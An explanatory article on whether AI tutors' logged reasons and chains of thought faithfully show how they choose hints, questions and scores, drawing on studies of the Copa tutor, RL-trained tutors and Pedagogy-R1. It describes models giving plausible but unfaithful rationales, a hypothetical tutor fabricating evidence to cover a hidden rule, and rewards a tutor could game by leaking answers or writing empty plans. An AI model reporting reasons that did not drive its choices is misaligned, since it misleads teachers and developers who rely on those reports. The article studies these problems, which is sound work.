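# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as an Explanation of AI Tutors' Decisions

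## What is an AI tutor's stated reasoning?

An AI tutor is a system that uses a language model to assess a student's work or understanding and choose how to respond. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to produce new text. Some AI tutors and graders give the student a hint, question or score and also write out why they chose it, so that teachers and researchers can examine the decision afterwards. Stated reasoning means any reasons of this kind that the system shows to people.

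An AI tutor's stated reasoning may or may not give the real basis of its decision. In an invented example, a student works out 2/3 + 3/4 and answers 5/7, when the right answer is 17/12. The tutor asks what 1/2 + 1/2 would come to by the same method. In a log for the teacher, it writes that the student "added straight across", meaning that the student added the top numbers (2 + 3 = 5) and the bottom numbers (3 + 4 = 7). The question looks like good teaching, because adding straight across turns 1/2 + 1/2 into 2/4, which is just a half again, and the student may notice that something has gone wrong.

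### What the tutor decides

The tutor made several decisions to produce that one question. It inferred something about what the student knows, chose a type of teaching move, and put the move into words. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases a design framework for tutors on much the same division. The paper's tutor, Copa, helps pairs of high-school students build computer models of motion. Its moves include probing what the students understand, suggesting a concrete action, and pushing them to extend what they know. The type of move a tutor chooses for a turn is its dialogue policy. In the fractions example, the policy is to probe understanding, and the question about halves is one way of wording it.

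A tutor's inferences about a student usually last beyond the turn in which it makes them. An adaptive system needs a learner model, a stored estimate of what a student knows, is doing and needs. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes two loops in which tutoring systems have traditionally used this model. An inner loop gives hints and feedback within a task, and an outer loop updates the learner model from what happened in the task and plans which tasks come next. So if the tutor records "adds straight across" in the learner model by mistake, the student may spend next week on exercises for a problem they do not have.

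Scoring is also a decision, and often the one with the most at stake. A grader might give the student one mark out of three and write that the attempt "shows a procedure but not a common denominator". A decision record stores the student data, the inferred evidence, the chosen move and the message sent, and links them together.

### Before the decision, after it, or out of sight

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, it runs a long calculation over the developer's instructions, the student's work, and whatever it has written so far. Any connection it makes between 5/7 and a question about halves is spread over billions of numerical parameters, not written in a line of code. Kieser and colleagues point out that this scale makes some standard techniques for explaining AI decisions impractical.

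A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before giving its answer or decision. A rationale is a justification that the model writes alongside or after a decision, whether or not the justification played any part in producing the decision. The order of writing matters because the model's own words become part of its input. Suppose the tutor writes the diagnosis "added straight across" and then a question for the student. The model computes the question partly from the diagnosis, so a different diagnosis could have led to a different question. If the tutor writes the question first, nothing it writes later can change that question.

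Reasoning that a model writes before a decision can influence that decision but may not, because the model can write out careful steps and then answer on some other basis. A rationale written after a decision cannot influence that decision, but it can influence the next one if the software keeps it in the conversation or the learner model. The order on a teacher's screen doesn't establish which came first, since a program can display the reasons above the score even though the model wrote the score first.

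Reasoning models write working text, sometimes a great deal of it, before their visible reply. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that the model writes this text into a scratchpad as an ordinary part of its response. Developers can read the scratchpad directly in GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. With most commercial models, the provider withholds the text or shows only a summary, and the text is then called hidden reasoning.

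A developer of school software cannot get the raw chain of thought of a Claude model at any setting, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide current in late November 2026. The developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but on the newest models the summary is off by default. According to its guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request, and it may require the developer's organisation to go through verification first. Google also outputs only optional "thought summaries" for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

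The practice of hiding a model's reasoning text dates from OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024. One of OpenAI's stated reasons was competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took this to mean that the company did not want rivals training their own models on the text. He was unhappy with the decision because it kept developers from seeing key details of how the model had handled their prompts.

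A second restriction affects tutors that have to log their reasons. Anthropic warns that a prompt telling a Claude model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before it answers can trigger a refusal. Developers may still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, which makes the log more likely to contain rationales. Even a reason logged before the tutor's question may have been written after the hidden reasoning. If the model had already settled on the question about halves in that hidden reasoning, the logged reason is closer to a rationale, but it looks like a chain of thought and the teacher can't tell the difference from the log.

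### One sentence, three possible origins

Suppose the tutor's instructions contain two items that the teacher does not see in the log. One is a standing instruction to ask the student to try the same method on 1/2 + 1/2 after any first wrong answer in adding fractions. The other is a note from last month that this student "adds tops and bottoms". At least three processes could then have produced the same log entry and question.

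In one case, the model detects that 5 is 2 + 3 and 7 is 3 + 4, and it asks the question because of this diagnosis. The log entry then accurately describes how the model chose the question.

In another case, the tutor asks the question because of its standing instruction, and would have asked it after any wrong answer. The tutor also correctly describes the student's arithmetic, but that description did not affect its decision to ask the question.

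Alternatively, the model may base both the log entry and the question on the old note, using 5/7 only as a sign that the student made a mistake. The entry then repeats last month's finding, although it reads like a new finding from today's work.

Changing the student's answer might distinguish these cases, but reading the entry more closely will not. Suppose the student had made a different mistake, finding the common denominator but adding the original numerators to get 5/12.

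| What produced the question | Log entry if the answer were 5/12 | Question if the answer were 5/12 | Is the original entry faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from the student's answer | Changes | Changes, for example to how many twelfths make 2/3 | Yes |
| Standing instruction | Changes | Stays the same | No |
| Old note | Stays the same, and is now false | Stays the same | No |

This is a counterfactual test: it changes one feature of the input and checks whether the decision and the stated reasons change accordingly.

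Plausibility is how sensible stated reasoning seems to a reader. It is the same in all three cases because the words are the same. Faithfulness is how accurately stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision. The entry is faithful only in the case where the tutor made its diagnosis from the student's answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that altering a step would affect the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, which it does not when someone gives respectable reasons for a choice made on other grounds. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. The reasoning must also be sound by the standards of the field. In the standing instruction example, the stated reasoning fails relevance and dependence, because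 the tutor would ask the same question if "added straight across" were replaced with its opposite. In the old note example, it fails completeness, because the entry leaves out the cause that mattered most.

Soundness fits less well with the rest. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning correctly. For a tutor, it seems better to treat soundness separately. If the student guessed 5/7 at random, and the model mistook the guess for a method and chose its question accordingly, the log entry is a faithful record of a wrong diagnosis, which a teacher would want to see.

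Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation can be a simplified account that gets the important causes right, rather than a transcript of every internal operation. They discuss a case similar to the fractions example, in which Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the activity resembled a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other features that did the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A teacher would have accepted that description, even though it left out the lookup route.

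People use the word "interpretability" in two senses. The broad sense concerns whether humans can understand an account of a system's behaviour. Cohn and colleagues apply this to tutors, meaning the extent to which someone can use the system's records to trace a message back through policy and evidence to the student's data. Barez and colleagues use a stricter sense, the feasibility of getting *faithful* explanations. The fractions log would count as interpretable for Cohn and colleagues in all three cases, because each time a teacher can follow the trail from 5/7 to the diagnosis to the question. Under the stricter definition, that trail counts only if the tutor actually reached its decision that way.

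Researchers confuse a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation often enough to matter. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort them by the claims they made. In 21.7% of the papers, the main method or a safety claim relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation.

### What people want the reasons for

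A teacher mostly wants to correct mistakes. If the log entry is "added straight across" but the teacher knows that the student copied 5/7 from a neighbour, the teacher can correct the diagnosis before it affects later lessons. If a grader took off two marks for a missing common denominator but the student had written one in the margin, the teacher or student can contest the score. Kieser and colleagues connect this with European law, where the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act both aim to let people understand and challenge automated decisions about them. The AI Act classifies most educational uses of AI as high-risk. Kieser and colleagues also discuss a proposal that students should be able to see and change a system's learner model of them.

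Researchers and developers want to study and improve the tutor. They ask whether it probes too often, whether it treats some groups of students differently, and which part to change when it goes wrong. Kieser and colleagues argue that explanations help developers find unintended biases.

Teachers and developers need different things from the text. Where the standing instruction produced the question, the log entry can still help the teacher, because it accurately describes what the student did. But it would mislead a developer, who might spend a week refining the tutor's diagnosis of fraction errors and find that the questions never change. The case of the old note is worse for the teacher, because the entry makes last month's judgement look like new evidence. A teacher who reads it thinks that two observations agree when there has been only one.

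Human teachers are also unreliable when they explain their own decisions. Kieser and colleagues note this problem when they compare written AI explanations with people's spoken justifications, which suffer from distorted memory and errors of reconstruction. The comparison lowers the standard one might set for an AI tutor, but its explanations still need checking because one tutor may repeat the same fault across thousands of students. Checking is also easier in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the tutor with 5/12 in place of 5/7, whereas a teacher can't mark the same script again with no memory of the first time.

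### Tutors that ran on rules

Older tutoring systems had much less of this problem. For a model-tracing tutor, experts write explicit rules for the steps a competent student would take and for common wrong steps. The program compares each step a student enters with the steps the rules can generate. In the fractions example, a rule might be that if the problem is a/b + c/d and the student enters (a + c)/(b + d), the program records "added straight across" and asks about 1/2 + 1/2. If the teacher wants to know why the student got that question, the program can show the rule. This reason is faithful by design, because the same rule selected the question.

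Constraint-based tutors check a student's work against conditions that every correct solution must satisfy, such as finding a common denominator before adding fractions, and respond when the work breaks one. Open learner models show the student or teacher the system's stored estimate of the student's skill, perhaps as a bar at 30% for "adding fractions with different denominators". A teacher can see from this what the system has concluded about the student, but not necessarily how it chose today's question.

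The older tutors could still misdiagnose a student, because the same rule fires whether the student guessed 5/7 or got it by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. The rules also took experts a long time to write, and they covered only what the experts had foreseen. A student who typed "I thought the bottom number was just how many there are altogether" would have got nothing useful from a program that accepted only fractions.

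In a comparison of tutoring frameworks, Cohn and colleagues rate model tracing, constraint-based modelling and the classic tutoring architecture as interpretable and as having an explicit learner model, but as unsuited to open-ended work and dialogue. They rate existing tutors built on language models the opposite way on each point. The comparison introduces their own framework, which gets full marks on every criterion, but the contrast between the older and newer systems follows from how each works. In a rule-based tutor, deleting the rule for adding straight across removes both the log entry and the question. A developer working with a language model can only edit the instructions and then test whether the question changes along with the reason.

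## How is a tutor made to record the evidence for each decision?

A developer can also split a tutor's work into stages, have a language model write down its reasons at each stage, and store what each stage passes to the next. If the tutor then asks a strange question, a researcher can look for the stage where the problem began. Evidence-Decision-Feedback (EDF) is a framework for building such tutors. Cohn and colleagues developed it over four years of design work with students, teachers and learning scientists, and used it to build a tutor called Copa. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2026) describes Copa in more detail under the name CoSMoAgent.

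### Evidence, decision and feedback

EDF has three modules. In the Evidence module, teachers and designers choose which student data the system should monitor, and the system uses the data to keep a learner model up to date. The Decision module uses the learner model to select a teaching purpose, such as building the students' confidence, and a dialogue policy to serve it. The Feedback module turns the policy into a message. When the students reply, the system stores the reply as new evidence and updates the learner model before the next turn.

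Theories of learning constrain the last two modules. The most important is Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A tutor that keeps to this zone wouldn't hand over a finished program or keep asking about something the students had already mastered.

The Evidence module is based on evidence-centred design, a method for designing assessments that Robert Mislevy and colleagues described in 2003. The designer decides what they want to claim about a learner, works out what the learner would have to do to support that claim, and sets tasks that give the learner a chance to do it. EngageAI's *Designing Pedagogically Sound Conversational Agents* (2026) applies the method to classroom chatbots, so that teachers' wishes and curricular goals guide how the chatbot interprets what students do and say. EDF also draws on stealth assessment,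 which Valerie Shute described in 2011 in work on computer games. The game assesses players from the way they play, without stopping for a test.

For example, a designer may want to claim that two students know how to set up a simulation of a moving truck. One sign would be that they give the truck a starting position and velocity before the simulation runs. The software can find this in the students' program without asking them anything.

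Cohn and colleagues call a tutor interpretable if people can understand its output by seeing how "observable input data is reflected in evidentiary representations and policy explanations". In practice, people do this by comparing the text of the log, the evidence and the question, but a match between them doesn't show that one led to another.

Cohn and colleagues criticize tutors that explain their feedback only through a chain of thought, arguing that such explanations are usually superficial and leave the decision process opaque. Yet each EDF module also relies on chain-of-thought prompting to produce its reasons. The division into modules adds handovers that the software controls. The Decision module can use only the data that the software passes to it, and it may still ignore some of that data.

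### From clicks to a learner model

Copa works inside C2STEM, a program in which pairs of students simulate moving objects by fitting together blocks of code. They might make a truck speed up, cruise and stop, or make a drone drop a package on a target. C2STEM logs each action, the code currently on the screen, and the part of the task the students are working on. The software then translates the raw entries into plain words, such as changing `set_block1234_vel_4` to "Set Velocity to 4 m/s".

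The software also checks the students' code against a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. The pair's task mastery is the percentage of criteria that their code meets. A researcher who doubts a figure of 45% can recheck the code against the rubric. The labels that Copa adds next are harder to verify because they are a language model's judgements.

Three agents make these judgements, each a language model with its own instructions, inputs and job. The StrategyAgent looks at the students' last ten actions and labels the strategy they are using. If they change something, run the simulation and then change something else, it may choose TINKERING (systematic trial and error). If they keep adding blocks without testing them, it may choose DEPTH_FIRST_ENACTING. In the classroom study, 11 pairs of students aged 15 and 16 used Copa in three sessions each (the EDF paper counts the 33 sessions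 as 33 pairs). A pair made about 213 actions per session, so each strategy label covers only a short stretch of their work.

The AssessmentAgent chooses a learner state based on the strategy, the current code and the students' earlier states. If the code has no errors but the students built it with a poor strategy, the state is EXPLORING. If bugs remain after repeated attempts, it is STRUGGLING. A mistake by the StrategyAgent can therefore change the learner state, and a developer would need both agents' records to find where the mistake began.

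The KnowledgeAgent compares the students' code with an expert's full-credit solution and uses the gap to estimate the students' zone of proximal development. It identifies their next step and searches stored knowledge about difficulties earlier students had with C2STEM. It searches using both the gap and the students' question, so it can find relevant help for students who struggle to put their problem into words.

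*Personalizing Student-Agent Interactions Using Log-Contextualized Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) examined an earlier version of Copa that used this kind of search. Everyone in its focus groups said that Copa had helped them and that its information was accurate, but some students complained of bad suggestions, including one that "ended up making the code worse". With a record of the gap and the retrieved text, a developer could tell whether the comparison, the search or the final wording had caused a bad suggestion.

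Four of Copa's agents write "evidence" alongside their outputs. The StrategyAgent's evidence justifies its choice of strategy, the AssessmentAgent's the learner state, and the KnowledgeAgent's the gap it has found. The evidence from the DialogueAgent, which talks to the students, concerns its reading of their message and its choice of policy. Evidence-centred design uses "evidence" to mean something the student did, but the evidence in Copa's log is a model's written account of what the student did, which can be wrong.

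The agents share one learner model, which includes the students' actions, code and task mastery. The Evidence agents update it in the background so that their slower reasoning doesn't delay the conversation. If a student asked a question before the latest update finished, the DialogueAgent would answer from a slightly older version of the learner model. To reconstruct that decision, a researcher would need to know which version the agent had read.

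### Choosing a policy and a message

When the students send a message, the DialogueAgent classifies it by dialogue state, such as INFORMATION_SEEKING or DEMONSTRATES_UNDERSTANDING. It uses this state and the learner model to choose a policy, then writes a reply that carries out the policy. It chooses PROBE_UNDERSTANDING if the students want a direct solution or reveal a misconception, SUGGEST_ACTION if they know enough to take a concrete step, and PUSH_LIMIT if they are ready to go beyond what they have shown they can do.

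Copa used all three policies with one pair working on the truck simulation. When their task mastery was 0%, the pair reported that the truck wasn't starting at −60 metres. Copa probed by asking what would happen if the starting values were set only after the simulation had begun. At 65%, it suggested replacing a number in their code with the speed limit variable. When they had finished, it invited them to change some values and see what happened.

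EDF has separate modules for decision and feedback, but in Copa the DialogueAgent does both, because a single agent replies faster. It may write the policy and the message in one response. If so, the software could not control how the policy is passed to the message, and the text itself would be the only link between them.

### One turn: where to drop the package

During the drone task, two students asked Copa, "How do we know where to drop the package?" Copa replied by asking which factors they thought "decide how far the package travels before it hits the ground". One student immediately objected, "That's not what I asked it at all!"

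Copa's question does lead to the answer. The factors are speed, height and gravity. If the drone flies at 10 metres per second, 20 metres above the ground, and gravity is 10 m/s², the package falls for √(2 × 20 ÷ 10) = 2 seconds. It keeps moving forward at 10 metres per second, so the students should release it 20 metres before the target.

Cohn and colleagues published the students' question and Copa's reply, and reported that the reply was a probe. The table's entries for the rest of the chain are invented.

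| Stage | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | `set_block2207_drop_40` | Invented |
| Processed action | Set drop position to 40 m | Invented |
| StrategyAgent | TINKERING. Evidence: "They change the drop position and test it each time." | Invented |
| AssessmentAgent | DEBUGGING. Evidence: "The package misses the target and they are still adjusting the code." | Invented |
| KnowledgeAgent | Next step: calculate the drop position. Evidence: "The expert solution uses speed and height, but theirs uses a typed number." | Invented |
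| Students' message | They ask how to know where to drop the package. | Published |
| Dialogue state | INFORMATION_SEEKING. Evidence: "They ask how to find the drop position." | Invented |
| Policy | PROBE_UNDERSTANDING. Evidence: "They want a solution but have not explained what affects the fall." | Policy published, evidence invented |
| Copa's message | It asks what decides how far the package travels. | Published |

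With a log like this, a teacher could tell the annoyed student that Copa had treated the question as a request for a direct solution. Similarly, one educator who discussed the study's findings suggested that Copa should explain to students why it keeps asking questions.

The log would also make it seem that the whole chain led to the reply, when the students' message alone might have been enough. Copa's instructions call for a probe when students want a direct solution, and the DialogueAgent could have written this one from the task and the question alone. The other three agents' entries could all be accurate and still have had no effect on the reply.

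Some other exchanges give better evidence that Copa used the students' code. One pair took 288 actions without consulting Copa, then told it that their packages were dropping correctly and asked whether the code was good. Copa identified problems in how the code updated the packages' velocity and position. The students hadn't mentioned these problems, so Copa most likely found them in the code. The exchange doesn't show that the agents' written evidence affected the reply, because the DialogueAgent has access to the code through the learner model.

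### Was the evidence written before the decision?

It is unclear from the published descriptions of Copa whether an agent writes its evidence before or after its decision. Cohn and colleagues write that the agents "emit evidence with their outputs, using CoT [chain of thought] to justify decisions". A chain of thought would come before the decision, but a justification could come after it.

Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its decision can depend on a small detail of the prompt. Developers often have a model fill in a form with named fields, which it normally completes from top to bottom. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used such a form for AI judges that assessed a tutor's conversations. The "reasoning" field came before the "decision" field, so the judge wrote its reasons first. If the fields were swapped,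 the judge would write its decision first, and the reasons would be a rationale for a decision already made.

The order between Copa's agents is clearer, because the StrategyAgent has to produce a label before the DialogueAgent can use it. This holds even if the StrategyAgent wrote its evidence after the label. The evidence could influence the DialogueAgent only if the software passed it on with the label.

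Copa's three Evidence agents run on GPT-5, and OpenAI withholds its raw reasoning. The StrategyAgent could choose the label TINKERING in that hidden reasoning, so its evidence could be a rationale for a choice already made, even if the evidence comes before the label in the log.

The DialogueAgent runs on GPT-5-Chat, which Cohn and colleagues chose so that students would get replies quickly. GPT-5-Chat has no separate reasoning stage, so if its prompt asks for the evidence first, it writes the evidence before the policy. The hidden reasoning in Copa therefore mainly affects the assessment of the students, and a researcher has a better chance of seeing how the tutor chose its move.

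Cohn and colleagues followed their earlier method, CoTAL, and revised the prompts after four hour-long sessions in which 10 to 15 researchers tried Copa and gave feedback. Revising prompts this way can tie a tutor's reasons more closely to what teachers want, but it can't reveal hidden reasoning.

### Plans inside thinking tags

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor to start its turn by writing a plan between thinking tags, which are markers that separate a model's plan from its message. The software hid the plan from the student. The tutor is based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that researchers can run themselves, so they can read the full plan and know that it came before the message.

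The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The student was also a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The tutor and student had eight conversations about each maths problem, and each conversation received a score:

**score = solve rate + (acceptance − 1) × λ**

The solve rate is the share of correct answers when the student model attempts the problem eight times after the conversation. Acceptance is 1 if all the AI judges approve of the teaching and 0 if any rejects it. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for a rejection. Suppose the student answers correctly in six of the eight attempts and λ is 1.5. If the judges all approve, the score is 0.75. If one rejects the conversation because the tutor gave away the answer, the score is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75.

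An extra reward encourages the tutor to write plans. It is 0.5 multiplied by the share of the tutor's turns that have correctly opened and closed tags, and the tutor loses 0.5 for each badly formed tag. The reward doesn't depend on what the plan contains, so a tutor that wrote "this is a maths problem" between the tags on every turn would earn the full 0.5.

Training does influence the plan's content indirectly. The model computes its message partly from the plan, and when a conversation scores well, training makes the tutor's text in that conversation more likely. Helpful plans should therefore become more common. But the score covers the whole conversation, so a useless plan followed by a good message gets the same credit as a useful one.

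In one published example, the student must find the smallest m for which every roll (a, b) of two dice satisfies a² + b² ≤ m. The answer is 72, from a double six. The student gets 36 for a double six, notices that a six and a one give 37, and answers 37. In its plan, the tutor notes "an incorrect assumption about the edge cases" and decides to have the student recheck the greatest distance from the origin. It then asks the student to do so. A teacher could see roughly why the tutor asked this, but the plan doesn't mention that the student counted only one of the two sixes.

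In another example, the problem involves two perpendicular vectors. The plan contains the tutor's own method for solving it, and the message asks the student to find the relationship between x and y. The plan doesn't include an assessment of the student, which is understandable because the tutor is opening the conversation and has no work to assess. Still, a teacher who wanted to know why the tutor started with that hint would find only the mathematics behind it.

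Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues claim that the tags allow "human observability", and the examples support that claim, since people can read the plans. Whether the plans determine the messages is a separate matter, which the paper's main comparisons weren't designed to test. Those comparisons measure teaching quality, and the tutors with plans had mixed results:

| Training setup | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
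|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.5, no plans | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.5, with plans | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty, no plans | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Fixed penalty, with plans | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |

In the fixed-penalty setup, any rejection replaces the whole score with −1. The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates tutors' messages. With plans, the teaching score rose in both setups, but so did the share of conversations that gave away the solution, and the student's improvement rose in one setup and fell in the other. Each row represents a separately trained tutor, so some of the differences may come from variation between training runs. All the students were simulated.

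*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) criticises how this method tests the student. The student model retakes the same problem while it can still see the tutor's words, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the solve rate is to give away the answer. The 2026 method tests the student on a similar problem instead. Its tutors also use 2.4 to 6.2 times fewer thinking tokens, partly because the reward encourages shorter thinking. Shorter thinking suits a live conversation, but it may tell a teacher less about why the tutor chose a hint, depending on how much of the longer text was useful.

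### Training on teacher-like reasoning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Pedagogy-R1* that a lot of such text may not be worth reading. They trained language models to reason more like teachers, using exam questions for trainee teachers, student essays and transcripts of real maths lessons, among other material. The models answer multiple-choice questions, score essays and predict students' results. They don't talk to students, but a tutor has to make similar judgements before it replies.

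Lee and colleagues gave 5,000 items to a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and collected its reasoning and answers. They kept the 1,948 cases with correct answers and trained two smaller models on them. This filter checks the answer but not the reasoning. If QwQ-32B wrote irrelevant remarks about an essay's spelling and then gave the essay the right score, the remarks would go into the training data as an example of good reasoning.

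They also replaced the usual prompt to "reason step by step" with "Consider the pedagogical step by step", an approach they called Chain-of-Pedagogy. To choose between versions of the prompt, they read dozens of outputs from each and gave priority to interpretability, meaning how clearly the model expressed teaching strategies such as giving formative feedback. This criterion tests whether the model's reasoning is plausible rather than whether it is faithful.

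The larger of the two trained models scored 54.8% on questions about classroom decisions, while a comparison model trained on the same items with answers but no reasoning scored 23.4%. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning, but the two models had different starting points. Pedagogy-R1 started from a reasoning model that already scored 32.5% before this training. Adding the Chain-of-Pedagogy prompt, which asks the model to reason in more pedagogical terms, raised the trained model's score by only 0.04 percentage points.

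Two researchers examined the models' working text on 42 tasks and labelled where a model planned, checked criteria or questioned itself. Both labelled 14 of the texts independently and settled their differences by discussion, and one person labelled each of the others. They classed about 65% of the tokens as noise, meaning generic remarks and word-for-word repetitions of the question, so a teacher would have to read nearly three pages to find one page of reasons.

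Lee and colleagues found no self-questioning in any of the 42 texts when the models had the ordinary prompt, and a little when they had the Chain-of-Pedagogy prompt. They then had GPT-4.1 label the full set of data. Its labels showed a moderate amount of self-questioning even with the ordinary prompt, especially in questions about school subjects and predictions of students' results. They left a full comparison of the human and machine labels for future work, so it's unclear whether the difference comes from the larger sample or from GPT-4.1 applying the labels differently.

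Even reliable labels would only describe what the model wrote. Lee and colleagues did not run a counterfactual test of whether the self-questioning affected any answers.

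## Do a tutor's recorded reasons match its choices?

Cohn and colleagues tried Copa for six weeks in a high-school science class in Nashville, where the paper's lead author taught one two-hour session a week. The software logged 7,017 student actions, 238 turns of conversation, and the evidence Copa's agents recorded for each decision. The 11 pairs of students averaged about 22 turns each, which is a small sample for judging how a tutor makes decisions.

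### Measuring the match

Cohn and colleagues tested whether people could trace Copa's messages back to student data by scoring three links: data to evidence, evidence to decision, and decision to feedback. They compared each score with the average for shuffled pairs, such as evidence from one moment paired with the log from another.

| Link | Their name for it | Measure | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs |
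|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to evidence | Grounding | Keyword recall | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Evidence to decision | Alignment | Embedding similarity | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Decision to feedback | Faithfulness | Embedding similarity | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Keyword recall is the share of meaningful words in the log that also appear in the evidence. The calculation ignores words of three characters or fewer and reduces the rest to their stems, so "accelerates" matches "acceleration". A score of 0.43 means 43% of the log's keywords appear in the evidence.

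For the other two links, a small language model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

All three scores are well above their baselines, so Copa's records weren't boilerplate that would fit any student at any time. If the software had attached evidence to the wrong session, or the agents had written the same vague sentence every turn, the real pairs should have scored about the same as the shuffled ones.

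But none of the three scores compares the policy with what the other agents had inferred about the students' strategy, progress or gaps in knowledge. For the link from evidence to decision, Cohn and colleagues compared the policy with a summary of the dialogue state, and the DialogueAgent chooses both. The second and third scores could have been just as high even if the other agents had had no influence on the policy.

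Cohn and colleagues also use "faithfulness" more narrowly than Barez and colleagues do, to mean that Copa's message carries out its recorded policy. If the policy is to probe the students' understanding of gravity and the message asks about gravity, the score should be high. It would be equally high if the model had chosen the question first and then picked a policy label to match. In Barez and colleagues' sense, that label would be unfaithful, because it had no part in producing the question.

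### A hidden rule could score just as well

Suppose a log of the drone task contains three actions: "Set velocity to 4 m/s", "Set drop position to 40 m" and "Run simulation". Its four keywords are velocity, drop, position and simulation.

Tutor A decides to probe the students' understanding because they are trying out drop positions without calculating them. It writes, "They changed the drop position and tried again." This sentence contains two of the four keywords, so its recall is 0.5.

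Tutor B has an unstated rule to probe whenever task mastery is below 70%. The students are at 45%, so it probes. It then searches the log for a reason to record and writes the same sentence as Tutor A. If the two tutors also write the same policy and message, they get identical scores on all three links, even though only Tutor A recorded the reason behind its choice.

Suppose the students replace the typed 40 with a calculation based on speed and height, but their mastery stays at 45%. Tutor A stops probing and suggests a next step, while Tutor B writes new evidence about the calculation and probes again. Tutor B's evidence still matches the log, so shuffling the pairs wouldn't reveal the rule either.

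Keyword recall can also penalise a good explanation. If Tutor A had written "They are guessing instead of calculating", it would have given its actual reason but scored zero, while copying out the whole log would have scored 1.

A rule like Tutor B's is plausible. In a footnote, Cohn and colleagues report that Copa "chose not to probe students' knowledge if mastery was greater than 0.7". In their later paper on the same trial, they say that Copa seldom probed at high mastery because the students had stopped asking for direct answers and no longer showed misconceptions. So Copa may have responded to the mastery figure, to the students' messages, or to both.

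The same uncertainty affects the trial's main evidence that Copa adapted to its students. As mastery rose, Copa probed less (a correlation of −0.34), suggested actions more (0.33) and pushed students to extend their work more (0.42). These are sensible changes, but students further into a task also ask different questions, so a tutor that saw only their messages might have changed in much the same way.

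### What the shuffles can establish

Cohn and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all three links. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the paired texts had no true association. The researchers used 1,000 shuffles for each of the two embedding scores but only 100 for keyword recall, and 100 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low by themselves.

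Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain the correct calculation. If *b* of *m* random shuffles score at least as high as the real data, then:

**p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)**

The real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements, so the count starts at one. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With 1,000, it is 1/1,001, just under 0.001. (If shuffles can repeat, the exact value is slightly lower, but the difference is negligible when there are very many possible arrangements.) A common mistake is to divide *b* by *m*, which gives zero whenever no shuffle beats the real data. Cohn and colleagues don't explain how they got p < 0.001 from 100 shuffles.

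The keyword recall result would still be significant after this correction, since 0.0099 is well below the usual threshold of 0.05. How the pairs were shuffled matters more. Cohn and colleagues say the shuffling was random but don't mention restricting it to the same task or session. A shuffled pair could therefore combine a log about a truck with evidence about a drone, and the real pairs would have an advantage just because both texts mentioned packages. Shuffling only within a session would be a harder test, because it would show whether the evidence fitted that moment better than one ten minutes earlier.

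The test also assumes that the observations are independent, as Phipson and Smyth note. Copa's observations were not, because the same 11 pairs produced all of them and neighbouring entries often described nearly the same code. This dependence can make a result look more certain than it is.

### Checks against the recordings

Cohn and colleagues also checked Copa's inferences by hand against the students' conversations and screen recordings. Unlike word matching, these checks can show whether the evidence was true. If the StrategyAgent recorded that two students were testing their code systematically, a researcher could watch the recording to see whether they were. Cohn and colleagues say the checks suggest that Copa's reasoning was pedagogically sound, but they don't report how many inferences they found to be wrong.

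The students were less convinced that Copa followed their work. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.81 to the statement that its questions were appropriate, but only 2.69 to "I feel like Copa understood what I was doing". The low rating suggests that Copa's messages often failed to convey whatever it had inferred. It doesn't show that the logged evidence was wrong, because the students were judging the messages and not the logs, and some were annoyed that Copa withheld answers.

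Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational because they couldn't run a randomised trial. They also say that they didn't compare Copa with another tutor, studied adaptation only in relation to task mastery, and left a rigorous evaluation with teachers and other users for later. The later paper doesn't test interpretability again but cites the earlier scores.

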